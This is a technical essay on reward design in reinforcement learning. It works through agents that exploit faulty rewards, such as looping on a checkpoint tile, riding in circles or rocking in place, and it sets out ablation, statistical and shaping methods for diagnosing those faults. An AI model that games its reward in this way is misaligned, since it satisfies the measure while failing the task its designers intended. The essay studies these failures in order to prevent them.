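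Booth, Knox and colleagues used value iteration to measure how often people write rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), they asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The food is in one corner and the water in another. On each step the agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a discount factor and a learning algorithm.

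Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy, in at least one layout, did worse at the task than the best policy under the task's own score. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone and 1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good they were, as 83 percent of participants did, but had not worked out how the rewards would add up over time.

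Another reward worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. It gave 0.5 per step for hunger alone, 1 for neither hunger nor thirst, and −0.05 for both. A rough calculation shows why it failed. Each step of eating gains 0.5 over staying at the water, and each thirsty step on the way back loses 0.55. An agent that reaches the food before becoming thirsty can eat for about ten steps, which gains about 5. If the walk back takes 3 steps, it loses 1.65. If the walk takes 9 steps, it loses 4.95, and on most trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. An experimenter should therefore solve every layout the agent will meet, because a reward can favour the right behaviour in one layout and the wrong behaviour in another.

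The 53 percent figure comes from one-hour sessions in one environment, and most participants were students. The test was also strict, because a reward failed if its best policy scored even slightly below the task's best score. But the grids were at most 6 by 6, so every participant could have solved them exactly before submitting anything.

A reward can also pass the exact test but train an agent badly. Booth and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on the same reward, whose best policy was the right one in easy layouts. The agent spent about 232,000 of a million training steps without hunger under one algorithm and about a hundred under the other.

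### The reward term and the discount factor together

The comparison in the maze comes down to what a loop earns and what it costs to reach the goal two steps later. A loop earns 0.755, counting the discount within it. Delaying the goal by two steps costs $(1 - 0.95^2) \times 7.21 = 0.70$. More generally, if a cycle of $\ell$ steps returns the agent to the same state and earns a discounted total of $c$, repeating it forever beats finishing when

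$$c > (1 - \gamma^{\ell})\,F$$

The margin in the maze is small, and changing any one of five numbers is enough to make finishing worth more:

| Quantity | Present value | Finishing is worth more if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint reward | 1 | below 0.945 |
| Goal reward | 10 | above 10.69 |
| Step penalty | 0.1 | above 0.136 |
| Steps from tile to goal | 6 | 4 or fewer |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | between 0.64 and 0.945 |

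The two figures of 0.945 agree by coincidence. At a discount factor of 0.9, looping is worth 3.74 and finishing is worth 5.44. The checkpoint reward is the same as before, but a loop now earns 0.71 and the delay reduces the return by 1.03. At discount factors below 0.64, looping is again worth more than finishing.

In a maze of this length, the checkpoint reward and the discount factor together caused the looping. The same reward is harmless with a slightly lower discount factor, so a bug report that gives the reward but leaves out the discount factor doesn't contain enough information to reproduce the bug.

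Booth and colleagues found that the discount factor had large effects in training too. For one Hungry Thirsty reward, a thousand agents trained with a factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger during training, while a thousand trained with 0.99 averaged about 13,000. Because these totals cover the whole of training, they can't show whether the discount factor changed the best policy or only how quickly the agents learned. Solving the environment with each discount factor would answer that.

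### Cycles that pay

A reward that creates a positive cycle is suspect even before anyone computes any values. A positive cycle is a sequence of steps that brings the agent back to the state it started from with a net gain in reward. If the agent can repeat the cycle, it can keep collecting reward without finishing the task. In a small world without randomness, standard shortest-path algorithms such as Bellman–Ford can find every state from which the agent can reach a positive cycle.

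A positive cycle isn't always a fault. A simulated walker, for example, should earn reward with each stride for as long as it keeps going. A positive cycle suggests a fault only in tasks that should end, and even there discounting can make repeating the cycle worth less than finishing the task.

In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent earned extra reward for getting closer to the goal and lost nothing for riding away, it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal.

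In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) added a bonus of this kind to a gridworld. They gave each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that rises as the agent approaches the goal. The bonus was $\max(0,\ \Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$, so the agent was rewarded for moving to a state with higher potential but not penalised for moving to one with lower potential. Around any closed path on which the potential changes, this bonus adds up to half the total size of the rises and falls, which is always positive.

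When the bonus uses a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent can gain 0.118 each time it moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this forever gives a return of about 2.0 at a discount factor of 0.99. Walking straight along the same row to the goal would give less than 1.7, because the task reward is less than 1 and six steps of progress add at most 0.71. None of the 20 agents trained with this kind of bonus learned the task. This is consistent with the calculation, but an agent can also fail at a task without circling.

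One remedy is to reward the agent only once for each location. The agent in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) earned early rewards this way within 200 metres of its goal, and only while it was getting closer. This removes the incentive to circle through the same locations, but a longer path past more locations could still earn slightly more than a short one.

### A bonus that cancels

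Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot change which policies are best. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and theirs is potential-based:

$$F_{\text{shape}}(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The designer can choose any potential $\Phi$. To see why the bonus is harmless, add it up along a trajectory of $T$ steps:

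$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains each intermediate potential on entering a state and loses it on the next step, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term is zero if the episode ends in a state whose potential is zero, and it shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

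Suppose the maze's designer replaces the checkpoint reward with a shaping bonus whose potential is 1 on the tile and 0 everywhere else. Entering the tile now gives a reward of 0.95, and leaving it gives −1. An agent that walks from the tile to the goal receives the −1 once. An agent that loops also receives −1 but gets 0.95 when it re-enters the tile a step later, so each loop changes its return by $-1 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = -0.0975$. Repeated forever, the loops add up to $-0.0975/(1-0.95^2) = -1$, the same total as for the agent that walks to the goal.

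| Training reward | Looping | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and step terms only | −2.00 | 7.21 |
| With the checkpoint reward | 7.74 | 7.21 |
| With the shaping bonus instead | −3.00 | 6.21 |
| With both | 6.74 | 6.21 |

Finishing earns a much higher return than the unintended behaviour when the bonus replaces the checkpoint reward. Adding the bonus to the checkpoint reward doesn't help, because potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of behaviours, even when that ranking is bad.

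Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus may change which policies are best. It doesn't have to do so in every environment. For example, a checkpoint reward of 0.5 isn't potential-based, but finishing is still the best policy in the maze.

The guarantee's conditions are easy to break. In a task with several endings, a non-zero potential at the end of an episode stays in the summed reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this can change the best policy, since the leftover amount depends on where the episode ends. A designer who gave one exit a high potential might teach the agent to prefer that exit.

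The theorem implies that the total bonus over a whole episode is the same for every policy. People sometimes summarise this as "cycles earn nothing", which is not quite accurate because the bonus can vary within an episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps around a cycle can earn a positive bonus. If the potential is negative, one full trip around the cycle can even earn a small positive discounted bonus.

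A plot of undiscounted training reward can rank agents in the wrong order when the reward includes a potential-based bonus. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's conditions, the potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. An agent that stood still at the start for a full 324-step episode would collect an undiscounted bonus of 3.24, while one that reached the goal in 20 steps would collect about 2.0 in total, including the task reward. With discounting, reaching the goal is worth about 1.8 and standing still about 1.0.

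The theorem also guarantees little about behaviour during learning. In one of their environments, a line of lava with a single gap crossed the grid, and touching the lava ended the episode. Because the potential was negative before the end and zero after it, stepping into lava halfway along the path earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Early in training, agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava more than twice as often, even though dying is never the best choice over a whole episode.

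*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as a first guess at those values. A bad guess can mislead an agent for a while, but enough experience corrects it.

In a grid with a wall instead of lava, a few of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents that could see only the 5 by 5 cells around them got stuck in loops, even though their bonus was potential-based. The reward didn't favour those loops, so this was incomplete learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small bonus for standing still was causing the loops, so they shifted the potential to turn it into a penalty, but the loops remained.

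### Checks for a reward someone else wrote

Knox and colleagues turned problems like these into eight checks that a designer can apply to a written reward. Failing one of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The right-hand column shows how each check applies to the checkpoint maze.

| Check | The checkpoint maze |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide behaviour in an unsafe way, instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes: the checkpoint reward is guidance and isn't potential-based |
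| Does it rank two trajectories differently from people? | Yes: it ranks looping above finishing |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | The maze has no risky choices |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole in it? | Yes: they loop |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No, if the designer only wants a quick arrival |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Partly: every agent that reaches the goal has already earned a reward for the tile |
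| Did the designer tune it by watching agents? | The designer would have to say |
| Is the description of the problem incomplete? | No, as long as it includes the discount factor and the rule for ending episodes |

For the third check, suppose a driving reward gives 1 for a successful trip, −1 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. Parking is worth the same as driving with equal chances of success and a crash, so an agent maximising this reward would drive rather than park even if it crashed on 49 percent of its trips. Few people would accept that risk, and the check reveals it without any driving.

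Knox and colleagues applied the checks to rewards from 19 publications on autonomous driving and examined ten in detail. At least 13 of the 19 included shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. However, one came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies.

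These results are alarming, but they describe how the rewards rank outcomes and don't show that any trained car preferred to crash. A successful trip can still score higher than both parking and crashing, in which case the faulty ranking matters mainly when the agent can't drive well enough to succeed. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour those publications described. They suspect that the designers had already removed such loopholes by tuning the rewards through trial and error, since all eight teams that explained their process had worked that way. Such tuning can remove the loopholes that one algorithm finds but leave others that another algorithm might find.

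### From behaviour back to reward

The looping alone doesn't show that the agent values the tile, because many rewards would explain the same behaviour equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning, a formal method for finding a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, has the same problem.

If the maze's designer had given 1 point for leaving the tile instead of entering it, looping would be worth 8.26 and finishing 8.21, and the best actions would be the same as before in every cell. Nobody could tell from a complete record of a perfect agent's movements which of the two rewards it had trained on. A reward that gave nothing for the tile and −10 for the goal would also make looping one of the best policies, tied with every other way of avoiding the goal that has the same penalty per step.

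Adding any potential-based shaping bonus to a reward, or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, produces another reward with the same best policies, which makes the problem worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged. Over their sessions, Booth and colleagues' participants wrote 107 different rewards that all had the desired best policy in easy layouts, so the problem also arises in practice.

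Observing an agent in several situations narrows down which rewards could explain its behaviour. If the agent starts two steps beyond the tile and walks to the goal, that rules out the reward that punishes reaching the goal. To distinguish a reward for entering the tile from one for leaving it, an experimenter could move the goal one step closer and train again. Under the entry reward, looping would still score higher than finishing, by 7.74 to 7.69. Under the exit reward, finishing would score higher, by 8.69 to 8.26. Designing this test required having both candidate rewards in mind beforehand. Some differences between rewards also don't affect the best behaviour in any environment.

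The designer of a small agent can read the reward in the code but may still not know which part of it is responsible for the behaviour. In the maze, five different changes would make finishing worth more, and watching the agent loop for longer doesn't help to choose between them. The arithmetic also assumes that the agent has learned its values accurately, and a margin of 0.54 is small enough that an imperfect learner could get it wrong. Changing a term and training new agents shows whether they respond as the calculation predicts.

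## Retraining with reward terms removed

A reward term contributes to a behaviour if changing that term, and nothing else, changes how often trained agents show the behaviour. Testing this requires training new agents, because the policy of an already trained agent is fixed. Deleting the checkpoint reward from the score of an agent that already loops lowers its score, but the agent keeps looping.

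To state the claim exactly, let $w$ be the list of weights in the reward, and let $\rho_C(w)$ be the share of agents, over all seeds, that show behaviour class $C$ after training with those weights. The effect of term $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \rho_C(w) - \rho_C(w_{-i})$$

where $w_{-i}$ is the same list with the weight of term $i$ set to zero. A positive effect means that the term promotes the behaviour, and a negative one means that it suppresses it. Experiments that train again with a term removed or reweighted are reward-term ablations.

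For the checkpoint maze, the exact values predict an effect of 1 for the checkpoint reward, since competent agents should always loop with it and never without it. They predict an effect of 0 for the step penalty, because looping is still worth more than finishing without the penalty, but raising the penalty above 0.136 would stop the looping. Removing a term tests only a weight of zero, so an experimenter should also try weights above the present one.

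### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter should write the rule for detecting the behaviour before retraining. An experimenter who writes it after seeing the new agents can adjust it, even unintentionally, until a difference appears. For the maze, the experimenter could reuse the earlier rule of at least ten tile entries without reaching the goal, and count an agent as looping if at least half of its episodes meet that rule.

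The rule should also use the logged states rather than the reward. A detector that adds up checkpoint reward would find no looping in an agent trained without that reward term, even if the agent looped.

The basic set of rewards to train on is the full reward, the reward with each term removed, and each term alone. Removing a term shows whether the behaviour needs it when the others are present, and training on a term alone shows whether that term is enough to produce the behaviour. With three terms, this set plus a reward of zero covers all eight combinations. Agents with a reward of zero learn nothing, so they show how often aimless movement triggers the detector.

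A sweep then trains agents at several weights of one term. In the maze, the predicted looping rate jumps from 0 to 1 as the checkpoint reward passes 0.945. Real agents will probably change more gradually, because some will misjudge a small difference in value. A jump near the predicted weight is better evidence for the explanation than a single comparison between weights of 1 and 0, since few other explanations would predict a change at the same weight.

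Everything except the reward should stay the same, including the length of training, the network, the learning rate, the discount factor, the starting states and the time limit. Tuning the learning rate only for the full reward would make the comparison unfair, so the experimenter can either tune it for every reduced reward too or use one untuned setting throughout.

The size of the reward is harder to hold constant. Removing the goal term from the maze removes the reward of 10 and leaves none larger than 1, and some algorithms learn differently when rewards are small. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate could stop an agent from settling within a fixed training time. The experimenter can multiply the reduced reward by a constant to bring it to a typical size, which doesn't change which policies are best. As a control, some agents can be trained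 on the full reward multiplied by the same constant. If they loop at a different rate from agents trained on the original full reward, the size of the reward alone affects learning.

Some rewards adjust the sum of their terms before the agent receives it. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with a reward for reaching a target speed, minus penalties for turning, tilting and using torque. They replaced any negative total with zero. When the robot tilts badly, the total is zero with or without the small torque penalty. Removing that penalty does not change the reward at those moments, so an ablation measures the combined effect of the penalty and the cut-off at zero.

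### How many seeds

Each trained agent is one observation, however many episodes it runs.

Suppose 8 of 10 agents loop with the full reward and 1 of 10 loops with a term removed. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the term made no difference, the nine loopers could equally well be any nine of the twenty agents, which gives 167,960 possibilities. In 460 of them, eight or nine of the loopers fall in the first group. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 920, so the p-value is 920/167,960, or about 0.0055.

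With three agents in each group, the result is weak evidence even if all the agents in one group loop and none in the other do. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six agents, and two of them put all three in the same group, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10.

| Loop with the term | Loop without it | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.0055 |
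| 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.027 |

Ten seeds per group are enough to detect a term that determines whether most agents loop, but not one that changes the behaviour of only a few. The p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. The estimated effect is 70 percentage points in the third row and only 12 in the last, so both the p-value and the estimated effect belong in the report of an experiment.

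When a designer removes a reward term to stop looping, the absence of looping in a small group of retrained agents is only weak evidence that the problem is gone. If none of ten agents loops, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. If none of fifty loops, the bound falls to about 6 percent.

When an experimenter tests many terms, a simple way to limit false alarms is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The result of 8 against 1 meets the stricter threshold with nine tests but not with ten. Experimenters should also decide on the number of seeds beforehand, because adding seeds until the p-value drops below the threshold will eventually produce a false alarm.

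### When removing one term at a time misleads

Suppose the maze's designer lowers the checkpoint reward from 1 to 0.9. Looping is now worth 6.77 and finishing 7.21, so a competent agent finishes. An experimenter then removes each reward term in turn. Agents still finish without the checkpoint reward, but they loop when either the step penalty or the goal reward is removed. The experimenter could wrongly conclude from these results that the checkpoint reward has nothing to do with looping.

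The eight combinations of terms show otherwise:

| Terms in the reward | Looping is worth | Finishing is worth | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Checkpoint | 8.77 | 0 | Loop |
| Step | −2.00 | −0.53 | Finish |
| Goal | 0 | 7.74 | Finish |
| Checkpoint and step | 6.77 | −0.53 | Loop |
| Checkpoint and goal | 8.77 | 7.74 | Loop |
| Step and goal | −2.00 | 7.21 | Finish |
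| All three | 6.77 | 7.21 | Finish |

Looping gives the highest return under three of these rewards, all of which contain the checkpoint term. Removing that term from the full reward changed nothing because the other two terms together already prevented looping. Training on the checkpoint term alone would have shown right away that it encourages looping.

(With only the step penalty, the agent still walks to the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and so ends the penalties.)

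A designer who believed the first result might keep the checkpoint reward as a harmless aid to learning, and later drop the step penalty to simplify the code. The looping would then return, as it would after much smaller changes, such as lowering the step penalty from 0.1 to 0.07 or the goal reward from 10 to 9.4. A sweep over those weights would show how small a change makes the apparently safe reward fail.

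Removing one term at a time can miss the cause of a behaviour when two terms reward it. For example, two people might each add a reward of 1 for entering the tile, without noticing the other's. If either reward alone makes looping worth more than finishing, removing just one has no effect, and neither term appears to be the cause. Removing both stops the looping. Terms that reward similar events are therefore worth testing as a pair as well as separately.

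### Dividing an effect among the terms

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, combines all these comparisons into one number per term. This number is the change in the looping rate when the term is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the terms one at a time to an empty reward. The method averages over orders because the change depends on which terms are already there.

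In the maze with a checkpoint reward of 0.9, the three reward terms can be added in six orders. The looping rate is 1 if looping is worth strictly more than finishing, and 0 otherwise. Adding the checkpoint term raises the rate from 0 to 1 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and changes nothing in the two where it comes last, so its Shapley value is 4/6 = 2/3. The step penalty changes the rate only in the two orders where it comes last, lowering it from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/3, and the same reasoning gives −1/3 for the goal reward.

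In general, if $N$ is the set of all $n$ terms and $v(S)$ is the behaviour rate after training on the terms in $S$, the value of term $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before term $i$.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the looping rate under the full reward and the rate under no reward. In the maze, neither produces looping, so the three values add up to zero. The checkpoint term's value of 2/3 means that adding this term raises the looping rate by 2/3 on average, over all the orders in which the terms can be added. It doesn't mean that the term causes two thirds of the looping under the full reward, because there is none. The negative values mean that the step penalty and the goal reward tend to suppress looping.

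In the original maze, where the checkpoint reward is 1, the checkpoint term has a value of 1 and the other two terms have values of 0. The checkpoint term determines the outcome there whatever else is in the reward. In the maze with a checkpoint reward of 0.9, the other two terms can override it if both are present.

When every reward term is removed, all policies tie, so a convention is needed to break the tie. With real agents, the result can be measured instead. If agents trained with no reward meet the detector's rule at a rate $x$, the value of every term falls by $x/3$. The values also depend on how the experimenter divides the reward into terms, and they give weight to rewards that nobody would use, such as a step penalty alone. A designer who only wants to know whether a small change to the present reward is safe will learn more from a sweep.

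The method requires training many agents when the reward has many terms. Three terms have 8 combinations, so running ten seeds of each means training 80 agents, which is practical in a gridworld. Eleven terms have 2,048 combinations, and at an hour per agent, a single seed of each would take 85 days on one machine. To train fewer agents, experimenters can group related terms or estimate the averages from a random sample of orderings of the terms.

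### Evidence from legged robots

Rewards for training walking robots typically combine a task term with many small penalties, so researchers often run ablations. In most of these experiments, they measure performance but describe the gait only in words.

*PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to climb stairs. One reward term encouraged each foot to follow a planned path through its step, and another penalised a foot for touching the ground when it should have been in the air. In an unusually well-controlled experiment, the researchers removed each term in turn, kept everything else the same, and trained with five random seeds for each version of the reward. The table shows the share of 1,000 test runs that did not end early.

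| Reward | Median over seeds | Middle half of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.4% | 83.1–83.8% |
| Without the foot-path term | 75.5% | 74.9–76.2% |
| Without the contact penalty | 82.6% | 82.0–83.2% |

The foot-path term clearly matters. The evidence for the contact penalty is much weaker, because the middle halves of the two groups overlap. The 0.8-point difference is also smaller than the standard error of one agent's success rate over 1,000 runs, about 1.2 points. Five seeds are too few to show that the penalty improved anything, though Ntagkas and colleagues call it a smaller refinement.

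They also compared their reward with two from earlier work in an otherwise identical setup. On separate obstacles, the success rate was 84.8 percent with their reward and 75.6 and 70.2 percent with the other two. The rewards differ in several terms at once, so the comparison doesn't show which term made the difference.

In the simulations by Bohlinger and colleagues, with ten seeds per setting, adding penalties to the speed reward halved the number of falls during training without changing the speed the robot reached. This result is for the penalties as a group. Falls during training matter a great deal when each one can damage a real robot, but they may be a poor guide to how often the trained robot falls.

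#### Removing a term that suppresses a behaviour

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, trained a four-legged robot that has an arm on its back and can lift one leg to use as a second hand. Their reward included a gait term that compared how long each foot spent on the ground and in the air. When they trained the robot without this term, it bounced repeatedly, whether standing on four legs or three. It also fell consistently when they had it trace a shape with its arm and its raised leg while walking.

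A detector for unintended bouncing would need to check how many legs the robot is using. Zhu and colleagues wanted a trot on four legs but a kind of bounce on three, with the feet landing in a staggered order.

The experiment shows that the gait term suppressed the bouncing, but not what promoted it. The remaining reward still penalised every moment with fewer than three feet on the ground, so either bouncing had some compensating advantage or the robot had not learned to avoid it. Finding out would require removing other terms from the reduced reward. Likewise, the maze designer who removes the step penalty and sees the agents loop learns that the penalty suppressed looping, but not what promotes it.

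#### Changing the balance between terms

Some behaviours appear only when one term outweighs another. Sripada and Warrier (2025), in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, built a small robot from four upright blocks, modelled on TARS from the film *Interstellar*, and wanted a simulated version to learn to roll like a wheel. They added a reward for spinning to an existing reward for progress towards a target. When the progress term dominated, the robot learned a frog-like hop, twisting towards the target. When the spin term dominated, it rocked in place, which still earned the spinning reward.

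Neither term alone describes what Sripada and Warrier wanted, and no weighting they tried produced proper rolling. The robot rolled only after they also locked its outer hip joints at 90 degrees, which arranged its legs like the spokes of a wheel. The reward was therefore not the only reason the robot had failed to roll. Varying the reward weights on the unlocked robot could only have shown which unwanted gait each weighting produces.

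They describe what the robot learned but don't report how often it learned it. Each policy took less than 15 minutes to train on a laptop, so training ten seeds at each of two weightings would have taken less than five hours.

#### Terms that seem to do nothing

*Acrobotics* reports the most single removals of these studies. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025) trained a four-legged robot to cross an obstacle course, then retrained it, removing each of eleven reward terms in turn. The table shows seven of the results. Torque is the average of the summed squares of the joint torques, which they used as a rough measure of wasted effort.

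| Term removed | Course completed | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| None (90% prediction interval) | 87–100% | 14,526–15,990 |
| Change in action between steps | 0.2% | 16,136 |
| Torque | 1.2% | 31,588 |
| Collision | 44.9% | 17,535 |
| Trotting | 65.8% | 14,300 |
| Stumbling | 92.8% | 16,148 |
| Joint acceleration | 92.0% | 16,677 |
| Change in torque between steps | 89.5% | 14,996 |

Removing either the penalty for abrupt changes in action or the penalty for torque left the robot hardly able to complete the course. Removing the penalty for changes in torque made no detectable difference. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues claim in their text that it significantly affected the torque measure, but 14,996 lies well inside the interval. They suggest that this penalty had no effect because its coefficient was a million times smaller than that of the action penalty.

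That is plausible, but a coefficient doesn't show how much a term adds to the reward. Torques are larger numbers than actions, so the contributions of the two penalties probably differ by much less than a factor of a million. An experimenter can log the terms separately to see the typical size of each contribution, which is the coefficient times the typical size of the quantity it scales.

Alternatively, the action penalty may have produced the effect intended for both penalties, which Gagné-Labelle and colleagues describe as very similar in meaning. Removing both would not show which explanation is right, because the robot already fails without the action penalty. Raising the coefficient of the torque-change penalty would be more informative, since the term should start to have an effect if it was merely too small.

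The interval for the full reward comes from only four agents, and each removal contributes one value per measure. With eleven removals and three measures, there are 33 comparisons, and about three would fall outside a 90 percent interval by chance even if no term mattered. Since 22 did, many of the effects must be real. But a value just outside the interval, such as the torque figure for stumbling, could easily be due to chance.

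Their robot also exceeded its commanded speed by 41 percent on average. They attribute this to the reward term for moving towards the next target, which can reach its maximum even when the robot goes too fast, but they did not test this with an ablation. Removing that term would take away most of the task, so a better test would be to make it give less reward above the commanded speed and see whether the robot slows down.

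### When removing a term makes learning harder

A reward term can influence a behaviour without changing how much reward that behaviour earns. Without the checkpoint reward to guide them, some agents may never find the goal, and they won't loop either. Their looping rate of zero would look like a successful repair. Reporting the share of agents that reach the goal alongside the share that loop prevents this mistake.

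Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot*, found a way to separate the two kinds of influence. Their robot has four legs and a flexible spine, and each leg moves through a repeating cycle. Five reward terms concern moving and turning as commanded. A sixth, the coverage term, rewards each leg for using more of its cycle. They compared three scores during training:

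- the full reward, earned by agents trained on the full reward
- the reward without the coverage term, earned by those same agents
- the reward without the coverage term, earned by agents trained without it

The second score ended about 2 points above the third. Neither score includes the coverage term, so the gap arose because agents trained with that term had become better at the other five terms.

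The gaits also differed. When walking backwards, a robot trained on the full reward moved its legs through nearly their whole cycle, while one trained without the coverage term used less than a quarter of the cycle and hardly moved its legs.

The other five terms together give the more active gait a higher score, so the nearly still legs look like incomplete learning rather than behaviour those terms reward. The coverage term seems to have helped the robot find the better gait. This comparison takes little compute because it only requires scoring existing agents again. However, Liu and colleagues' curves average over episodes, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between seeds.

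Scoring without the removed term also matters for the tests on the physical robot, where the robot trained on the full reward had the higher total for all 22 commands. These totals appear to include the coverage term, which can add up to 0.02 per step, or 5 points over a 25-second test. For turning on the spot, the average difference was only 0.3 points (23.7 against 23.4), which could come entirely from the coverage term.

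In the checkpoint maze, an experimenter could also remove the checkpoint reward partway through training, once the agents reliably reach the tile and have seen the goal. If they then stop looping and finish the maze, the looping depended on the continuing reward. Since the exact values show that the remaining reward doesn't favour looping, agents that keep looping may have stopped exploring or may simply need more training. Starting some episodes near the goal would help to distinguish these two explanations.

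### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

An ablation measures a reward term's effect for a particular algorithm and its settings. The experiment measures an effect of 1 for the checkpoint reward at a discount factor of 0.95, but it should measure none at 0.9, where agents should finish the maze with or without that reward.

Booth and colleagues studied how far such results depend on the learner. They define a reward as overfit when it does better than some alternative in the settings where its designer tried it, but worse over a wider range of settings. Let $M$ be the task's true score, $D_1$ the settings the designer tried, and $D$ the wider range. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ with

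$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_1] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[M \mid r_2] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_1] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[M \mid r_2]$$

where each expectation is the average true score of agents trained on that reward in those settings.

To measure this, they swept the reward weights in Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They tried nine levels for each of the four reward values and discarded the combinations that obviously favoured the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They usually trained ten agents per reward function and setting, then ranked the reward functions by the true score accumulated during training. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

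Because that score covers the whole of training, a reward can fall in the ranking even if agents eventually learn the same behaviour from it. The result is still a good reason to doubt an ablation that uses only one algorithm, especially if it measures performance after a short training run.

Designers usually choose rewards in a way that invites this problem. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In the separate user study, they report that 68 percent of participants overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. (That can't be a share of all 30 participants, because no whole number of people out of 30 gives 68 percent.)

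Booth and colleagues also warn about experiments that remove part of an algorithm. If researchers tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may fall without it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. The same applies to removing a reward term. The designer probably chose the learning rate and the other weights with every term present, so those settings suit the full reward better than the reduced one. A drop in performance is then poor evidence that the missing term was useful in itself.

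The choice of learning algorithm can greatly affect a robot's behaviour. Bohlinger and colleagues trained a robot dog built by MAB Robotics to walk forwards on an office floor, using two algorithms. With CrossQ, it reached 0.85 metres per second. With SAC, it learned to jump heavily with its front legs and reached 0.013 metres per second. An experimenter who saw only the SAC run might have spent days looking for the reward term responsible for the jumping. But these were single runs that also differed in how often the robot chose an action and how its movements were smoothed, so the algorithm may not be the whole explanation.

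Once the main comparison gives a clear result, repeating it with a second algorithm is more useful than adding seeds. In the maze, two algorithms that both learn accurate values should agree on the effect of the checkpoint reward. If they disagree, at least one has not learned the reward well, and comparing both with the exact solution shows which.

### Behaviour that appears under every reward

Sometimes a behaviour remains no matter which reward term the experimenter removes. In *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) trained teams of two knights and two archers to survive waves of zombies in a small game. Some zombies carry shields that only knights can break, so the two kinds of agent have different jobs. The thesis compares seven reward functions, including the unmodified one and others that share reward across the team or reward survival.

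Different rewards reproducibly led to different formations, such as a dense group of mixed roles or a front line of knights with archers behind. But agents also coordinated under the unmodified reward. Ševčík concludes that reward shaping affects the form of cooperation but doesn't create it from nothing.

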